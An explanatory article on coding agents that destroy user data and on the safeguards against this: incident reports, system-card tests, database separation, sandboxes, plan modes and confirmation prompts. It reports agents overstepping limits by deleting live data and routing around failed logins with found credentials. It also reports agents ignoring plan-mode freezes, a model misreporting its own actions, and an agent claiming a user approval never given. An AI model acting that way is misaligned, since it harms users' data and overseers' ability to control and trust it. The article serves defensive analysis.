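Claude Code appears in 97 reports, Codex in 61, Cursor in 37, Gemini in 32 and Copilot in 28. These counts don't give the chance that an agent will destroy something in a given session, because nobody counted the sessions that went well. If people ran ten times as many sessions with Claude Code as with Copilot, Claude Code would have fewer reports per session. The counts also depend on where users complain. About 71% of the reports come from GitHub issues, which raises the counts for products whose makers take bug reports there.

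A bigger collection does not fix this. *The Agent Incident Registry*, which covers events disclosed between 2022 and 2026, separates real harm from demonstrations more carefully than most lists. It records the Replit deletion as a real loss, but classifies a crafted email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer. Even so, the registry contains only failures that somebody made public.

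OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes closest to measuring how often agents make such mistakes. Before releasing Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks that its staff had given Codex. For each task, it gave Astra the conversation up to the last turn and had it generate a new last turn. It did the same with GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship from July. Another language model simulated the results of the agent's commands, and a monitoring model graded the behaviour from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking.

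Sol received 73 flags at severity 3 or above, about one per 740 tasks (0.135%). Astra received 34, about one per 1,600 (0.063%). A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

These rates cover more than deletion, because Severity 3 also includes switching off monitoring and uploading private code. None of the four examples OpenAI published for Astra involved lost data. In one, the agent extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Searching for credentials, which is how Crane's agent found its token, was actually more common with Astra than with Sol.

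The monitor also judged behaviour largely from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. OpenAI reports in the same document that Astra's chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating information, so part of the apparent improvement could come from weaker detection. An honest mistake, like the one with the "~" file, may also leave no sign in the reasoning.

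### Training and testing the model

A developer can try to train a model not to destroy things, then test whether the training worked. By December 2025, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2-Codex included a section on data-destructive actions (OpenAI, 2025). Its later cards give scores for several models, where 1 is the best possible score.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) describes two tests. One measures whether the model preserves a user's changes and avoids accidental destruction. In the other, which is harder, the agent works for a long time in a folder that a user is also changing, then has to undo its own work and leave the user's alone. Resetting the whole folder would be easier, but it would erase both. OpenAI trained its agents for this task by having them revert their own changes after long sessions while protecting simulated user work.

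In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) described a test in which testers insert user changes and data into the agent's task to see if the agent overwrites them. For earlier models, OpenAI had relied partly on cautionary instructions in the prompt. It trained the GPT-5.6 models to do without those instructions while also making them more autonomous.

| Model | Avoids destructive actions (April card) | Preserves user work when reverting (April card) | Avoids overwriting (July card) |
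|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.18 | – |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.08 | – |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.53 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | – | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | – | 0.73 |

Scores rose until GPT-5.5, but not steadily. GPT-5.3-Codex improved a great deal on the basic test and got worse on the harder one. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored slightly below GPT-5.5, though OpenAI describes it as still strong. Both models scored 0.44 on the combined measure of finishing the task correctly and leaving the user's data intact. Luna, the cheapest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was clearly worse, which matters if customers give routine clean-up jobs to cheap models.

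A good score on these tests does not guarantee restraint elsewhere. GPT-5.5 had the best avoidance score in April, but the newsletter writer thezvi noted in *GPT 5.5* that it took more aggressive actions than GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's simulation with internal tasks. He counted this as backsliding.

OpenAI tested Astra in simulated office software, including email, messaging and project management. The tasks had ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases and Astra in none. When OpenAI added its usual policy on when to ask the user for approval, the rate was zero for all four models tested. That is encouraging, and a little surprising given how often agents ignore instructions in the 290 reports. Perhaps an agent is less likely to lose track of a rule in a short test than in a session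 with hundreds of steps.

A test of how models respond to barriers is closer to what went wrong at PocketOS, where the agent found a way around a login that did not work. OpenAI gave its models tasks with obstacles such as an "access denied" error and counted how often they looked for another way to do the task. Sol did so in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had turned off the safeguards around the model. Still, Astra's rate is high for a model that scored zero on destructive actions.

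Anthropic runs tests for destructive actions too, but with its own tasks, so its scores would not be comparable with these.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, the safety team found that the model sometimes continued without asking the user's permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and communicating its actions.

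Neither this report nor Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* mentions any deleted data, so the decision was not a response to a destructive mistake. OpenAI was trying to reduce "model laziness", its name for stopping before a difficult task is complete. GPT-6.1 Astra was better at this than its predecessor but, according to Digital Trends, worse at staying within the limits users set. Jain described a difficult balance between keeping an agent within its scope and letting it push through obstacles.

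When a login fails, a persistent agent tries another route, while a restrained one stops and reports the problem. Training that rewards finishing the task will favour persistence unless it also penalises routes the user would not have allowed. Customers who want an agent that can run all night are asking for persistence, and do not always realise that it can also lead the agent to take such routes.

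### Why a lower error rate may not mean fewer losses

A model that makes fewer mistakes per action will cause fewer losses if people use it in the same way, but the number of losses also depends on how many actions agents take. If each action has a probability p of destroying something by mistake, the expected number of destructive mistakes over n actions is n × p. If the actions are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

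Suppose, for illustration, that a developer's agent takes 200 actions a day, 250 days a year, and makes one destructive mistake per 100,000 actions. She can expect half a mistake a year, with a 39% chance of at least one. She then switches to a new model that makes one mistake per million actions. She is pleased with it and leaves several agents running in parallel overnight, for a total of 5,000 actions a day. She can now expect 1.25 mistakes a year, with a 71% chance of at least one. Her expected number of mistakes would have stayed the same at 2,000 actions a day.

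In OpenAI's simulation, Astra received a little under half as many severe flags per task as Sol. At those rates, a team that switched from Sol to Astra and gave it more than about 2.1 times as many tasks would expect more severe flags in total.

This argument is weakest on how quickly use grows, because none of the measurements above track it, but there are reasons to expect growth. OpenAI presented GPT-5.5 as a model that asks for less guidance and keeps working until the job is done, which encourages people to give it longer jobs. People also trust an agent more after it has behaved well, as Yue did with OpenClaw.

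A better model could also reduce n by completing a task in fewer steps, or catch its own mistakes in time to reverse them. Error rates could also fall far enough to outweigh any plausible growth in use. But the record from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.1 Astra does not show a steady fall. Two of the three later flagship versions, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Astra, were worse than the version before at avoiding overwrites or staying within scope, and OpenAI caught GPT-6.1 Astra's regression only because it tested for it before release.

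The risk of a destructive mistake also varies from one action to the next. These mistakes seem to cluster in particular situations, such as when a database looks empty, a login fails or a folder is full of links. An agent might take a million harmless actions and then meet two such situations in an afternoon. In those situations, the risk depends less on the agent's average error rate than on what it can destroy.

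## Separating agents from live data

If the risk depends on what an agent can destroy, one remedy is to limit what it can change. Environment separation means giving the agent a development copy to work on and no power to change the live system. The teapot shop's agent would work on the fifty invented orders and could empty that table repeatedly without affecting real orders.

To be separate from live data, the copy an agent works on must have its own storage, so that changes to it affect nothing else. The agent must also have no credentials for changing the live system and no way to find any. A developer can test a setup by imagining that the agent runs the most destructive command available to it. If that would delete real data, such as customer orders, the environments are not separate, even if one is labeled "test".

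Unlike separation, a backup helps only after data is lost. Replit offers one that restores a live database to an earlier moment, but according to Replit's *Production Databases*, the customer has to restore the app's code separately. A planning-only mode prevents the agent from changing even the copy, so it cannot test its work. A rule in a prompt, such as Lemkin's code freeze, works only if the agent follows it, whereas separation would have worked regardless.

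### Replit's two databases

Since the SaaStr deletion, Replit has stopped using a single database for both the preview and the live app. According to its *Development and production databases*, Replit now creates a development database with every app and a production database when the customer publishes. The agent can change the development database but not the production database.

Programs find their database through a setting called DATABASE_URL, which holds its address and, usually, a password. On Replit, this setting points to the development database in the agent's sessions and to the live database in the published app. The same code therefore works in both places, and the agent never has to choose an address. In the Supabase case, the agent had to choose and gave the live address to a tool meant for a scratch copy.

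The agent can still look at live data through a read replica, a copy that Replit keeps up to date and that the agent can query but not change. Some bugs appear only with real data. Suppose the shop's checkout crashes for one customer whose surname contains an apostrophe. The agent can find her record in the replica, add an invented customer with a similar name to the development database, and fix the code there. A very recent order may take a moment to appear in the replica.

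Customers can edit live records themselves by turning on a switch in the database tool. They can also weaken the separation unintentionally by connecting the app to an outside database and saving its address among the app's secrets. Replit's restriction applies to the databases it manages, so an agent that could read the outside database's address might be able to change its live data. Replit advises customers to check for such connections.

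Replit also tells customers not to paste the live database's address into a chat, because it includes the password. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a thread on Replit's forum, one user recommends having the agent write a script that pushes development data into the live database, and says this worked with databases hosted by Neon, which Replit also uses for its live databases. The separation therefore depends partly on customers not giving the agent the password, even when doing so would be convenient.

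### From beta to the end of the shared databases

Replit first offered separate development and live databases as a beta for new apps. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that the live database began empty and that developers had to carry changes over by hand. Replit promised to extend the split to everyone and to move existing apps automatically.

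The change confused some customers. In *Development Database?*, a forum user describes opening the database panel and finding the label "Development Database" on a database that real users depended on, with no live database listed. Another participant explained that Replit had so far changed only the display and would split existing apps' databases later. For a time, then, the agent could still change live data in a database labeled as development.

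On 4 December 2025, Replit began hosting new development databases on its own servers. Only the app can connect to these, whereas anyone with the address of an older one could change its contents.

Some older apps were harder to separate. When a customer copied another app, which Replit calls remixing, the copy kept the original's database address, so two apps and their published versions could all write to the same tables. Replit shut down these shared databases on 8 June 2026, nearly eleven months after the deletion. It warned owners to move beforehand or risk downtime and permanent data loss, the kind of loss that separation was meant to prevent. Some owners had to export their data, import it into the new development database and then copy it into a live one, which overwrites any data already there.

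Not everyone wanted the split. The user who started the thread about keeping databases in sync understood the reasons for it but found it "a little annoying" during rapid development, and asked how to go back. One reply suggested pointing the live app at the development database, which would again expose live data to the agent, as in Lemkin's case.

### How a change to the copy still reaches live data

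The agent cannot change the live database directly, but some of its work requires changes there. If it adds a delivery-notes field to the shop's order form, the published form will fail unless the live orders table gets a new column. When the app is published, Replit therefore applies the structure of the development database (its tables and columns) to the live one, without copying the rows.

Replit generates these changes with an adapted version of drizzle-kit rather than with the language model. Drizzle-kit compares two database structures and produces the commands that would turn one into the other. Thom explains in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit* that the comparison happens only at publishing, so a column that the agent adds and then removes before publishing produces no commands. Replit then tries the commands on a temporary copy of the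 live database, flags any that could remove data, and lets the customer test the app against that copy. It applies them to the live database after the customer approves.

Comparing structures is predictable, but it takes no account of what the data is worth. Suppose the shop's agent decides that the phone column in the customer table is clutter and drops it. In development this destroys fifty invented numbers. At publishing, the live table has a column that the development table lacks, so the program proposes:

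`ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN phone`

If the owner approves, the database deletes every real customer's phone number. The new version of the site no longer uses that column, so it runs normally, and the owner may notice the loss only when a courier needs to call someone.

The risk is harder to see when the agent renames a column. If it changes "phone" to "mobile", the development table has lost one column and gained another, and the table structures alone don't show whether the agent renamed a column or deleted one and added another. Replit asks the customer which it was, and its documentation warns that the old column's data is lost unless the customer confirms the rename. A customer who leaves the database entirely to the agent may not know the answer.

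The forum post *I need a manual refresh/clear from Replit engineer* describes a publishing step that proposed dropping a column called idempotency_key from three tables. Such a column usually holds an identifier that keeps a system from processing the same payment or sign-up twice. The user wrote that the columns existed in development and blamed an outdated record of the database structure in the publishing system, a diagnosis nobody has confirmed. The safeguard worked, because the user noticed the proposal and did not publish, but nine days after writing to Replit's support the user still could not update the app.

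Another thread, *Support for moving and updating databases between dev and production*, concerns a customer who used their own scripts to change the database structure. The development database intentionally had 84 tables and the live one 71. The customer had set Replit to ignore such changes, but a dialogue about conflicts appeared anyway. They asked whether pressing "Submit" would alter the live database, and an approval step gives little protection when the person approving cannot tell what it will do.

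Before the split, a bad command from the agent emptied the live table as soon as it ran. Now the deletion reaches the live table only if a person approves it after a comparison and a warning. The agent still has as much freedom in development as it had before.

### Sandboxes on a user's own computer

Replit can separate the databases because it runs both. When an agent works on a developer's laptop, it runs with her privileges, and her project is stored alongside her photographs, passwords and other work. The closest equivalent on a laptop is a sandbox.

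Programs have to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open, change or delete files. With Landlock on Linux or Seatbelt on a Mac, the harness sets which folders a command may change, and the kernel applies the limit to that command and to any program it starts. The limit doesn't depend on how the command is worded, so it also stops deletions outside those folders that a filter on shell commands misses.

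Some sandboxes go further and put the agent in a microVM, a small virtual computer with its own kernel. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, built one for Macs. It automatically gives the agent access to the current project folder, because people already use Claude Code that way. He acknowledges that the agent can therefore read, edit or destroy anything in that folder. MicroVMs are harder to break out of than containers, which share the computer's own kernel, but this mainly helps against attackers or agents trying to escape. A simpler sandbox would usually stop an agent that mistypes a folder name.

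Products differ in whether they sandbox the agent by default. In the comparison by Zhong and colleagues, Codex and Cursor do, though a command that fails in the sandbox can be run outside it. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot in VS Code have a sandbox that the user must turn on. OpenCode, an open-source agent, has none. The comparison describes 2026 and may soon be out of date because vendors often change these settings.

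Adoption of sandboxes seems to be limited. Prasakis surveyed 68 people who use coding agents and found that 26 were using a sandbox, 7 had stopped and 35 had never used one. Of those who had never used one, 21 had never considered it and 9 thought the benefit was not worth the effort. About a third of the sample worked in security and may be more careful than most. But Prasakis recruited through his own network and his university, and treats the results as anecdotal. Some of those who said "never" may be wrong, since 26 of the 68 used Codex, which has a sandbox that its users may not have noticed.

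Developers who notice a sandbox often do so because something has stopped working. Building a program often requires downloading packages from the internet and storing them in a shared folder outside the project, and a strict sandbox blocks both. Zhong and colleagues also found reports of sandboxes blocking access to graphics processors. Some users switch the sandbox off altogether after repeated offers to rerun failed commands without it. Among the 33 current and former sandbox users in Prasakis's survey, 8 had trouble with networking, 8 with having to set up all their tools again and 7 with moving files in and out.

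Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI explained several cases in which GPT-5.6 deleted users' files, and the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced the explanation on his blog. Most often, the user had given Codex full access, with no sandbox and no automatic review. The model tried to create a temporary folder by changing HOME, the setting that holds the address of the user's home folder, and then deleted the real home folder by mistake. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI called such deletions extremely rare and said it would steer users towards safer permission modes and add safeguards. A sandbox confined to the project would have prevented the loss, because the kernel would have blocked the deletion.

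Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that the developer, Sebastien Guillemot, had asked Claude for a script to clear up the temporary files that agents leave behind. Claude's test confirmed that the script recognised his home folder as dangerous to delete, but the test's clean-up step reused the variable that held the folder's path and deleted the folder. Guillemot recovered most of his data. The check was sensible, but running it on the computer that held his files was a mistake.

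A sandbox that confines an agent to its project also leaves the project exposed. In 58% of the cases that Zhong and colleagues could classify, the harm stayed inside the project, so such a sandbox would not have prevented it, although Git could often have repaired it.

Plushcap, a site that summarises company blogs, reports that Replit sandboxes its agent at the operating-system level so that it cannot accidentally erase key files. In *Critical incident*, a thread on Cursor's forum about an agent that deleted a Documents folder, a reply that appears to come from Cursor advises doing destructive work in a cloud agent, a container or a virtual machine. This protects the developer's laptop as long as the agent does not have the developer's credentials.

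### Separation and the three main incidents

Replit's present arrangement would have stopped the deletion of Lemkin's data, because the agent's push would have affected only the development database. If the push had emptied the tables but kept their columns, Replit would have found no difference when publishing and left the live database unchanged. If it had removed the tables, Replit would have flagged the change and removed the live tables only if Lemkin approved. He would probably have refused, since he was already worried enough to write warnings in capitals.

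Separating the development and live databases would also have given him the code freeze he wanted, since the live app stays as it is until someone publishes. The records of invented people would have done less harm too, because a development database is the right place for fictional data. However, Replit lets customers copy the development database's contents into the live one, and warns that these may include test accounts.

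PocketOS already had separate staging and production environments, with different names, data and storage, and its agent was correctly working in staging. The only gap in the separation was the token that the agent found, which worked in both.

A sandbox might not have protected PocketOS either. One that blocked all network access would have stopped the request, but an agent repairing a staging system may need to contact the company that hosts it. Once the developer allows Railway's address, the sandbox lets through requests about production as well as staging. A sandbox that hid the file containing the token would have worked better, but Crane did not know that the file was dangerous.

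The Reddit developer's test copy was not fully separate from the live data because its linked folders had no storage of their own. Such links are a common way to save disk space and time, and they are harmless as long as programs only read through them. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports that the project's own script could not refresh the test copy in place, so the agent wrote a clean-up script. The agent had evidently anticipated the danger, since its script included a safeguard for linked folders, but the safeguard did not cover the folders nested below them.

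Those details would not have mattered if the developer had limited what the agent could change. The sandbox that Zhong and colleagues list for Claude Code relies on bubblewrap, a Linux program, and he was using Windows. He could still have run the agent under a second Windows account that could read the live folders but not change them. Windows would then have checked that account's rights to the real files behind each link and refused to delete them. He could also have tested the copy before starting the agent, by changing one file in each copied folder and checking whether the original changed too.

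## Planning-only modes

In a planning-only mode, an agent may read and propose but not change anything, even in a separate copy that it could otherwise change freely, until the user ends the mode. The owner of the teapot shop might use one to ask why her checkout is slow and how the agent would fix it before deciding whether to let it try. SaaStr counted the lack of such a mode among the five problems behind its loss, because Lemkin could discuss ideas with Replit's agent only in sessions where the agent could also change the app.

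### Chat, exploration and plans that await approval

Companies sell three different modes under names like "chat", "ask" and "plan". In a chat without tools, the model only produces text and cannot open files, so the user must paste in any code she wants to discuss. In read-only exploration, the agent can open and search files, so it can find the relevant code itself. In a plan for approval, the agent explores in the same way, then writes out the steps it would take and carries them out once the user approves them.

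Chat and exploration don't change the shop. A plan submitted for approval normally leads to changes, so it protects the shop only until the owner approves it.

A mode's name doesn't reliably show which kind it is. In *Planning-Mode outbreak*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user complained that the coding agent Antigravity had twice started work with its "Planning" setting on. Someone replied that the setting actually makes the model think harder, and that users who don't want changes have to tell the agent not to make any.

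### Withholding tools or giving an instruction

A harness can enforce a planning mode by withholding the tools that make changes or refusing every call to them. It can also leave all the tools available and add an instruction to the prompt. An agent with no tool that can delete files cannot delete them, even if it badly misreads the situation. An instruction alone protects the files only if the model obeys it, and Lemkin's agent disobeyed its instructions.

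Posit, which makes data analysis software, openly relies on an instruction to limit what its assistant does while planning. Posit's *Plan Mode* says the assistant "can still edit files, run code, or make any changes", but is instructed to avoid this "unless necessary". The agent decides what is necessary, and Crane's agent evidently judged it necessary to delete a volume. Windsurf's *Cascade Modes* lists all tools for both planning and writing code, and restricts only Ask mode to searching.

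Other makers enforce the limit in the harness. In xAI's *Plan Mode*, the agent can edit only the plan file until the user approves, and this review happens even if the user has turned on automatic approval for everything else. AgentScope, a kit for building agents, has a *Plan Mode* that rejects any tool outside a short list, and the agent cannot leave the mode until a person confirms.

An agent in a planning mode that withholds some tools may still be able to do damage with the others. The shell can list files or erase them, so a harness that keeps it available must check each command. MCP servers pose the same problem. Continue's *What is Plan mode?* describes a mode that blocks terminal commands and file edits but allows every MCP tool. If a user has connected a server that can delete databases, the agent could delete one while planning. Google's *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*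 describes a mode that allows only read-only MCP tools, which is safe if the tools are labelled correctly.

### Replit's plan mode

Masad promised the mode within days of the SaaStr deletion. "We heard the 'code freeze' pain loud and clear," he wrote, as quoted in *From vibe coding to vibe planning* (Sawers, 2025). Replit launched it on 5 September (Replit, 2025). According to Tessl, the mode stopped the agent from changing code but let it inspect the project, search documentation and propose a plan, which the customer could start by pressing "Start Building".

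In *New agent Build & Plan modes*, a thread on Replit's forum, a user asked the agent whether the planning mode was certain to prevent changes. The agent answered that it was not, and that the safety came from the user's review. This was the agent's reading of the documentation, not a statement by Replit. The agent also claimed that planning was free, but Replit's *Plan Mode* now states that customers pay for all work in the mode, so the agent's answer is weak evidence of how the mode works.

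Replit later admitted a failure in plan mode and announced a fix in *April 3, 2026* (2026). Before the fix, the agent "silently ignored" the switch if a customer turned plan mode on after the first message. A customer who switched partway through a build to discuss ideas safely was still talking to an agent that could change the app.

Replit has since made planning less separate from building. In an earlier version of *Plan vs. Build Mode*, Replit told customers to use a Plan switch to work out ideas without modifying code. By November 2026, it was telling them that the agent often proposes a plan "without a separate mode", and that they should say explicitly if they want a plan and no implementation. A customer who follows that advice relies on the agent to obey an instruction, as Lemkin did. Replit still documents the switch for people building an app in its editor, who would do better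 to use it.

### Claude Code, Cursor and Codex

Anthropic added a plan mode to Claude Code in June 2025, according to Sawers, so it was not a response to the Replit deletion a month later. Anthropic's documentation says that in this mode Claude reads files, runs commands to explore and writes a plan, but does not edit the source code. By default, a second model, called a classifier, reviews the shell commands. If the user has turned that off, any command outside a built-in read-only list needs the user's approval.

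Plan mode offers much less protection when users start Claude Code with the option to bypass permissions, which removes nearly all checks. In terminal sessions where that option is available, neither the classifier nor a prompt applies to commands during planning, and Claude Code does not block edits either, so plan mode is little more than an instruction to the model. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permissions bypassed.

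Cursor has separate modes for exploration and planning. Its table of modes lists Ask as read-only and Plan as able to edit files after approval. According to Cursor's *Plan mode*, the planning agent studies the code, may ask questions and writes a plan that the user can edit. Work begins when the user clicks Build.

Codex also has a plan mode, which Vaughan's *Planning Mode in Practice* (2026) describes as one of three ways of working with the agent. Codexlog's *Plan Mode*, an unofficial and unsigned guide, states that only the prompt enforces it. That would fit the advice in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, which tells users who want to chat or plan without changes to switch to a read-only permission setting. Codexlog recommends combining plan mode with a read-only sandbox, which still blocks changes if the model stops following the instruction to plan.

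### Agents that acted while planning

Cursor's forum has the best record of planning-mode failures, partly because Cursor's staff reply there. In *PLAN mode switches to AGENT mode without user input, causes extensive damage*, a user reported that Cursor left plan mode unprompted and carried out a half-finished plan, deleting some files and creating almost 50 others. The technical details are weak evidence because they come from a report that the user had Cursor write about itself. But when other customers described plans running without approval, Cursor's staff called it a "confirmed bug" in *AI implementing plans without acceptance* and a "known bug" in *Plan gets executed even if I didn't ask for it*.

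Another customer chose plan mode and also typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". According to *Catastrophic damage and chaos IN PLAN MODE*, the agent acknowledged the order, then started and stopped programs, some of them on a machine it had been told to leave alone. The customer quoted Cursor's instruction to the model that it "MUST NOT make any edits". A staff member called the case "a critical bug in Plan Mode constraint enforcement".

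In *Plan mode allows editing files still*, staff blamed "model-specific behavior" and told the customer to switch from Gemini 3 Pro to Claude 4.5 Sonnet or GPT-5, with which the mode worked more reliably. This advice suggests that the edits could happen because the harness was not refusing them. If it had been, the choice of model would hardly have mattered. Changing models did not fully fix the problem. In *Cursor edited a file while in plan mode*, a customer reported the same fault in a version from March 2026, using Claude Opus 4.6.

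Two reports involve approvals that the user never gave. In one of the Cursor threads, the agent claimed that the customer had written "Implement the plan as specified", which the customer denied. AI Productivity relays a single user's bug report about Claude Code, in which the tool that ends plan mode returned an approval by mistake and Claude then made destructive changes. An approval that arrives as text in the conversation is easier to get wrong than one the harness records when a person presses a button.

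### Why a planning mode does not enforce a freeze

A working plan mode would have let Lemkin keep asking questions during his code freeze without risk. SaaStr agrees but doubts that the mode would "truly enforce code freezes". The objection is sound, because a planning mode covers one session, while a freeze is supposed to cover the whole project. If Lemkin had planned safely all evening and opened an ordinary session the next morning, the agent could again have changed anything in the project.

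A planning mode in one chat does not restrict an agent working elsewhere. In October 2026, Replit introduced a Monitoring Agent that investigates problems in live apps and attempts to fix them, according to Releasebot's *Replit Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Customers can turn on an experimental setting that publishes its fixes automatically. With that setting on, the agent could put a new version of an app online while the customer was discussing plans in a read-only chat.

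A real freeze would need a project lock enforced by the server that publishes the app. While the lock was on, the server would refuse changes to the live code, settings and table structure from every person and agent. Only a named person could lift it, from a page no agent could reach. SaaStr asks for much the same thing, which it calls "immutable deployment controls". Replit's separate databases already provide part of this protection, but a lock would also stop a colleague or an automatic fix from publishing. The updates Releasebot lists from 28 August to 13 November 2026 include no such lock.

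The teapot shop has to keep taking orders, so the lock could not make the live database read-only. It would have to let the app add orders while blocking commands that drop or empty the orders table. A database can do this if the app and the maintenance tools use different credentials. The owner would also need a way to publish an urgent repair if the checkout broke, but making that easier would weaken the freeze.

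### What users do with a plan

Public figures on how often people choose a planning mode are scarce. Vaughan's impression is that most developers try it once, then either leave it on permanently or switch it off after it slows down a trivial task. A few enthusiasts discussed the mode in *Plan Mode is 3 months old*, a thread among Replit customers. One wondered whether it was redundant, another was a "religious user", and a third planned outside Replit altogether. One participant used it mainly for debugging, asking the agent to explain an error and questioning its proposed fix before letting it build.

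There is better evidence that people read the plans they get. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of requests to approve a single action. Choosing to keep planning probably counts as a rejection, so many users may have rejected plans because they wanted a different design, not because they spotted a danger. Still, users who reject this many plans are evidently not approving them out of habit.

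After approving a plan, users can easily let the agent carry it out unattended, though how many do so is unknown. Claude Code's approval menu lists the option to proceed in auto mode, where a classifier reviews actions instead of the user, before the option to approve each edit by hand. An Anthropic course describes an engineer refining and approving a plan, after which Claude applies the changes without a prompt for each edit. Replit lets customers run an approved plan in the background. By default, the changes wait for another review, but customers can have Replit apply them automatically.

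Users can also approve a plan by accident. In Claude Code, pressing Shift+Tab leaves plan mode, but if the approval prompt is open, it approves the plan.

### "Clean up the old test copy"

Suppose the Reddit developer had started in a planning mode that worked perfectly. The agent reads his folders and proposes the repairs, ending with "clean up the old test copy and rebuild it". He sees nothing wrong, because that is what he asked for, and approves the plan. The agent then writes a clean-up script that follows the links and deletes his live files.

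He could not have found the fault by reading the plan, because the agent had not yet written the script that contained it. If the plan had mentioned the agent's safeguard for linked folders, which was faulty, he might have approved the plan with more confidence.

A more specific plan would have helped. While exploring, the agent could have listed every link in the test copy and where it led. The plan could also have given the expected number of deletions, about 7,300, and required the agent to stop if the count was higher. A trial run of the script that printed the files instead of deleting them would have listed about 55,550. The trial would have to find files the same way as the real deletion, because a separate listing that did not follow the links would have shown only about 7,300. A strict planning mode would not let the agent write the script, so the trial run has to come after the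 user approves the plan, and the user must ask the agent to stop again before the real deletion.

Vague instructions cause similar trouble on a smaller scale. Anthropic records in its internal incident log that an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted remote Git branches, which are separate lines of work on a shared server. If an agent copies a user's ambiguous phrase into its plan, the user may approve the plan without realizing that the agent understands the phrase differently.

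Approval also does not confine the agent to the steps in the plan. PocketOS lost its database when its agent hit a login problem during routine work and deleted a volume, which a plan written beforehand would probably not have mentioned. In Claude Code, approving a plan changes which actions need permission from then on. Users can set lasting limits with deny rules, which block chosen tools in every mode, even with permissions bypassed, but they have to decide what to block before they know what will go wrong.

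## Confirmation prompts and approval fatigue

A confirmation gate pauses an agent just before it acts, until a person or a substitute check approves the action. Unlike a plan, a gate applies to the exact command, which the user can refuse without giving up the rest of the task.

### One command at a time

Suppose the owner of the teapot shop asks her agent why the order page is slow. The agent first proposes to list the project's files. Before running a command, the harness checks it against rules that determine whether to run it, ask her or refuse. The rules allow listing files, so the harness runs the command without asking her. Next the agent proposes to delete a folder of old logs. No rule allows this, so the session pauses and a prompt shows her the command. She can approve it once, approve it and all similar commands from then on, or refuse. Later the agent proposes to publish the site,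 which her settings forbid, so the harness refuses without asking her.

When a user refuses to let an agent delete a folder of logs, the agent may not run that command, but it can't tell whether she objects to losing that folder or to deleting anything at all. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends that tools distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach. The study interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115.

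A rule checks the text of a command, not its effect, and the prompt usually shows the user the same text, so it may give them just as little information. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a prompt that Codex showed a user who wanted to replace one word in a file. It contained a short script that checked for the file, edited it and searched the result, and it included an option to stop asking about that type of edit. A request to run a project's setup script is shorter but no easier to judge, because it gives only the script's name.

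Most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs. Some only ask whether to allow the action, with no context. Prompts for file edits are often better, because they can show what will change.

### How often people approve

Approval fatigue is the habit of approving prompts without reading them because there are so many. Zhong and colleagues list the user's review among the causes in 105 of their 290 reports. In 80 of the 105, the user had let actions through automatically, which they attribute to the hundreds of prompts a session can produce. In 31 of the 105, the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the action.

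Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of prompts. In August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97%. These figures are weak evidence of fatigue, since most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too. If one command in 200 is dangerous, a reader who never makes a mistake would still approve 99.5% of commands.

Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or told it to stop asking about shell commands. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that allows some shell commands without asking. Anthropic says 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules broad enough to have the same effect, but it doesn't make clear whether those are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule.

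Across all users, an average of 25% of interactive sessions start with permissions bypassed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) grouped people who had signed up after 19 September 2025 by how long they had used the product. New users ran about 20% of their sessions with full automatic approval, and the share passed 40% as they gained experience, according to a summary by CFA UK, a professional body for investment managers. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some had evidently moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in.

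The best evidence on whether people read the prompts comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it ran nothing dangerous. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

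The testers had none of their own data at stake, which probably made them less careful than a shop owner would be with her own orders. Anthropic also had a product to promote. But the test command was clearly dangerous, unlike the harmless-looking one that emptied the Supabase developer's database.

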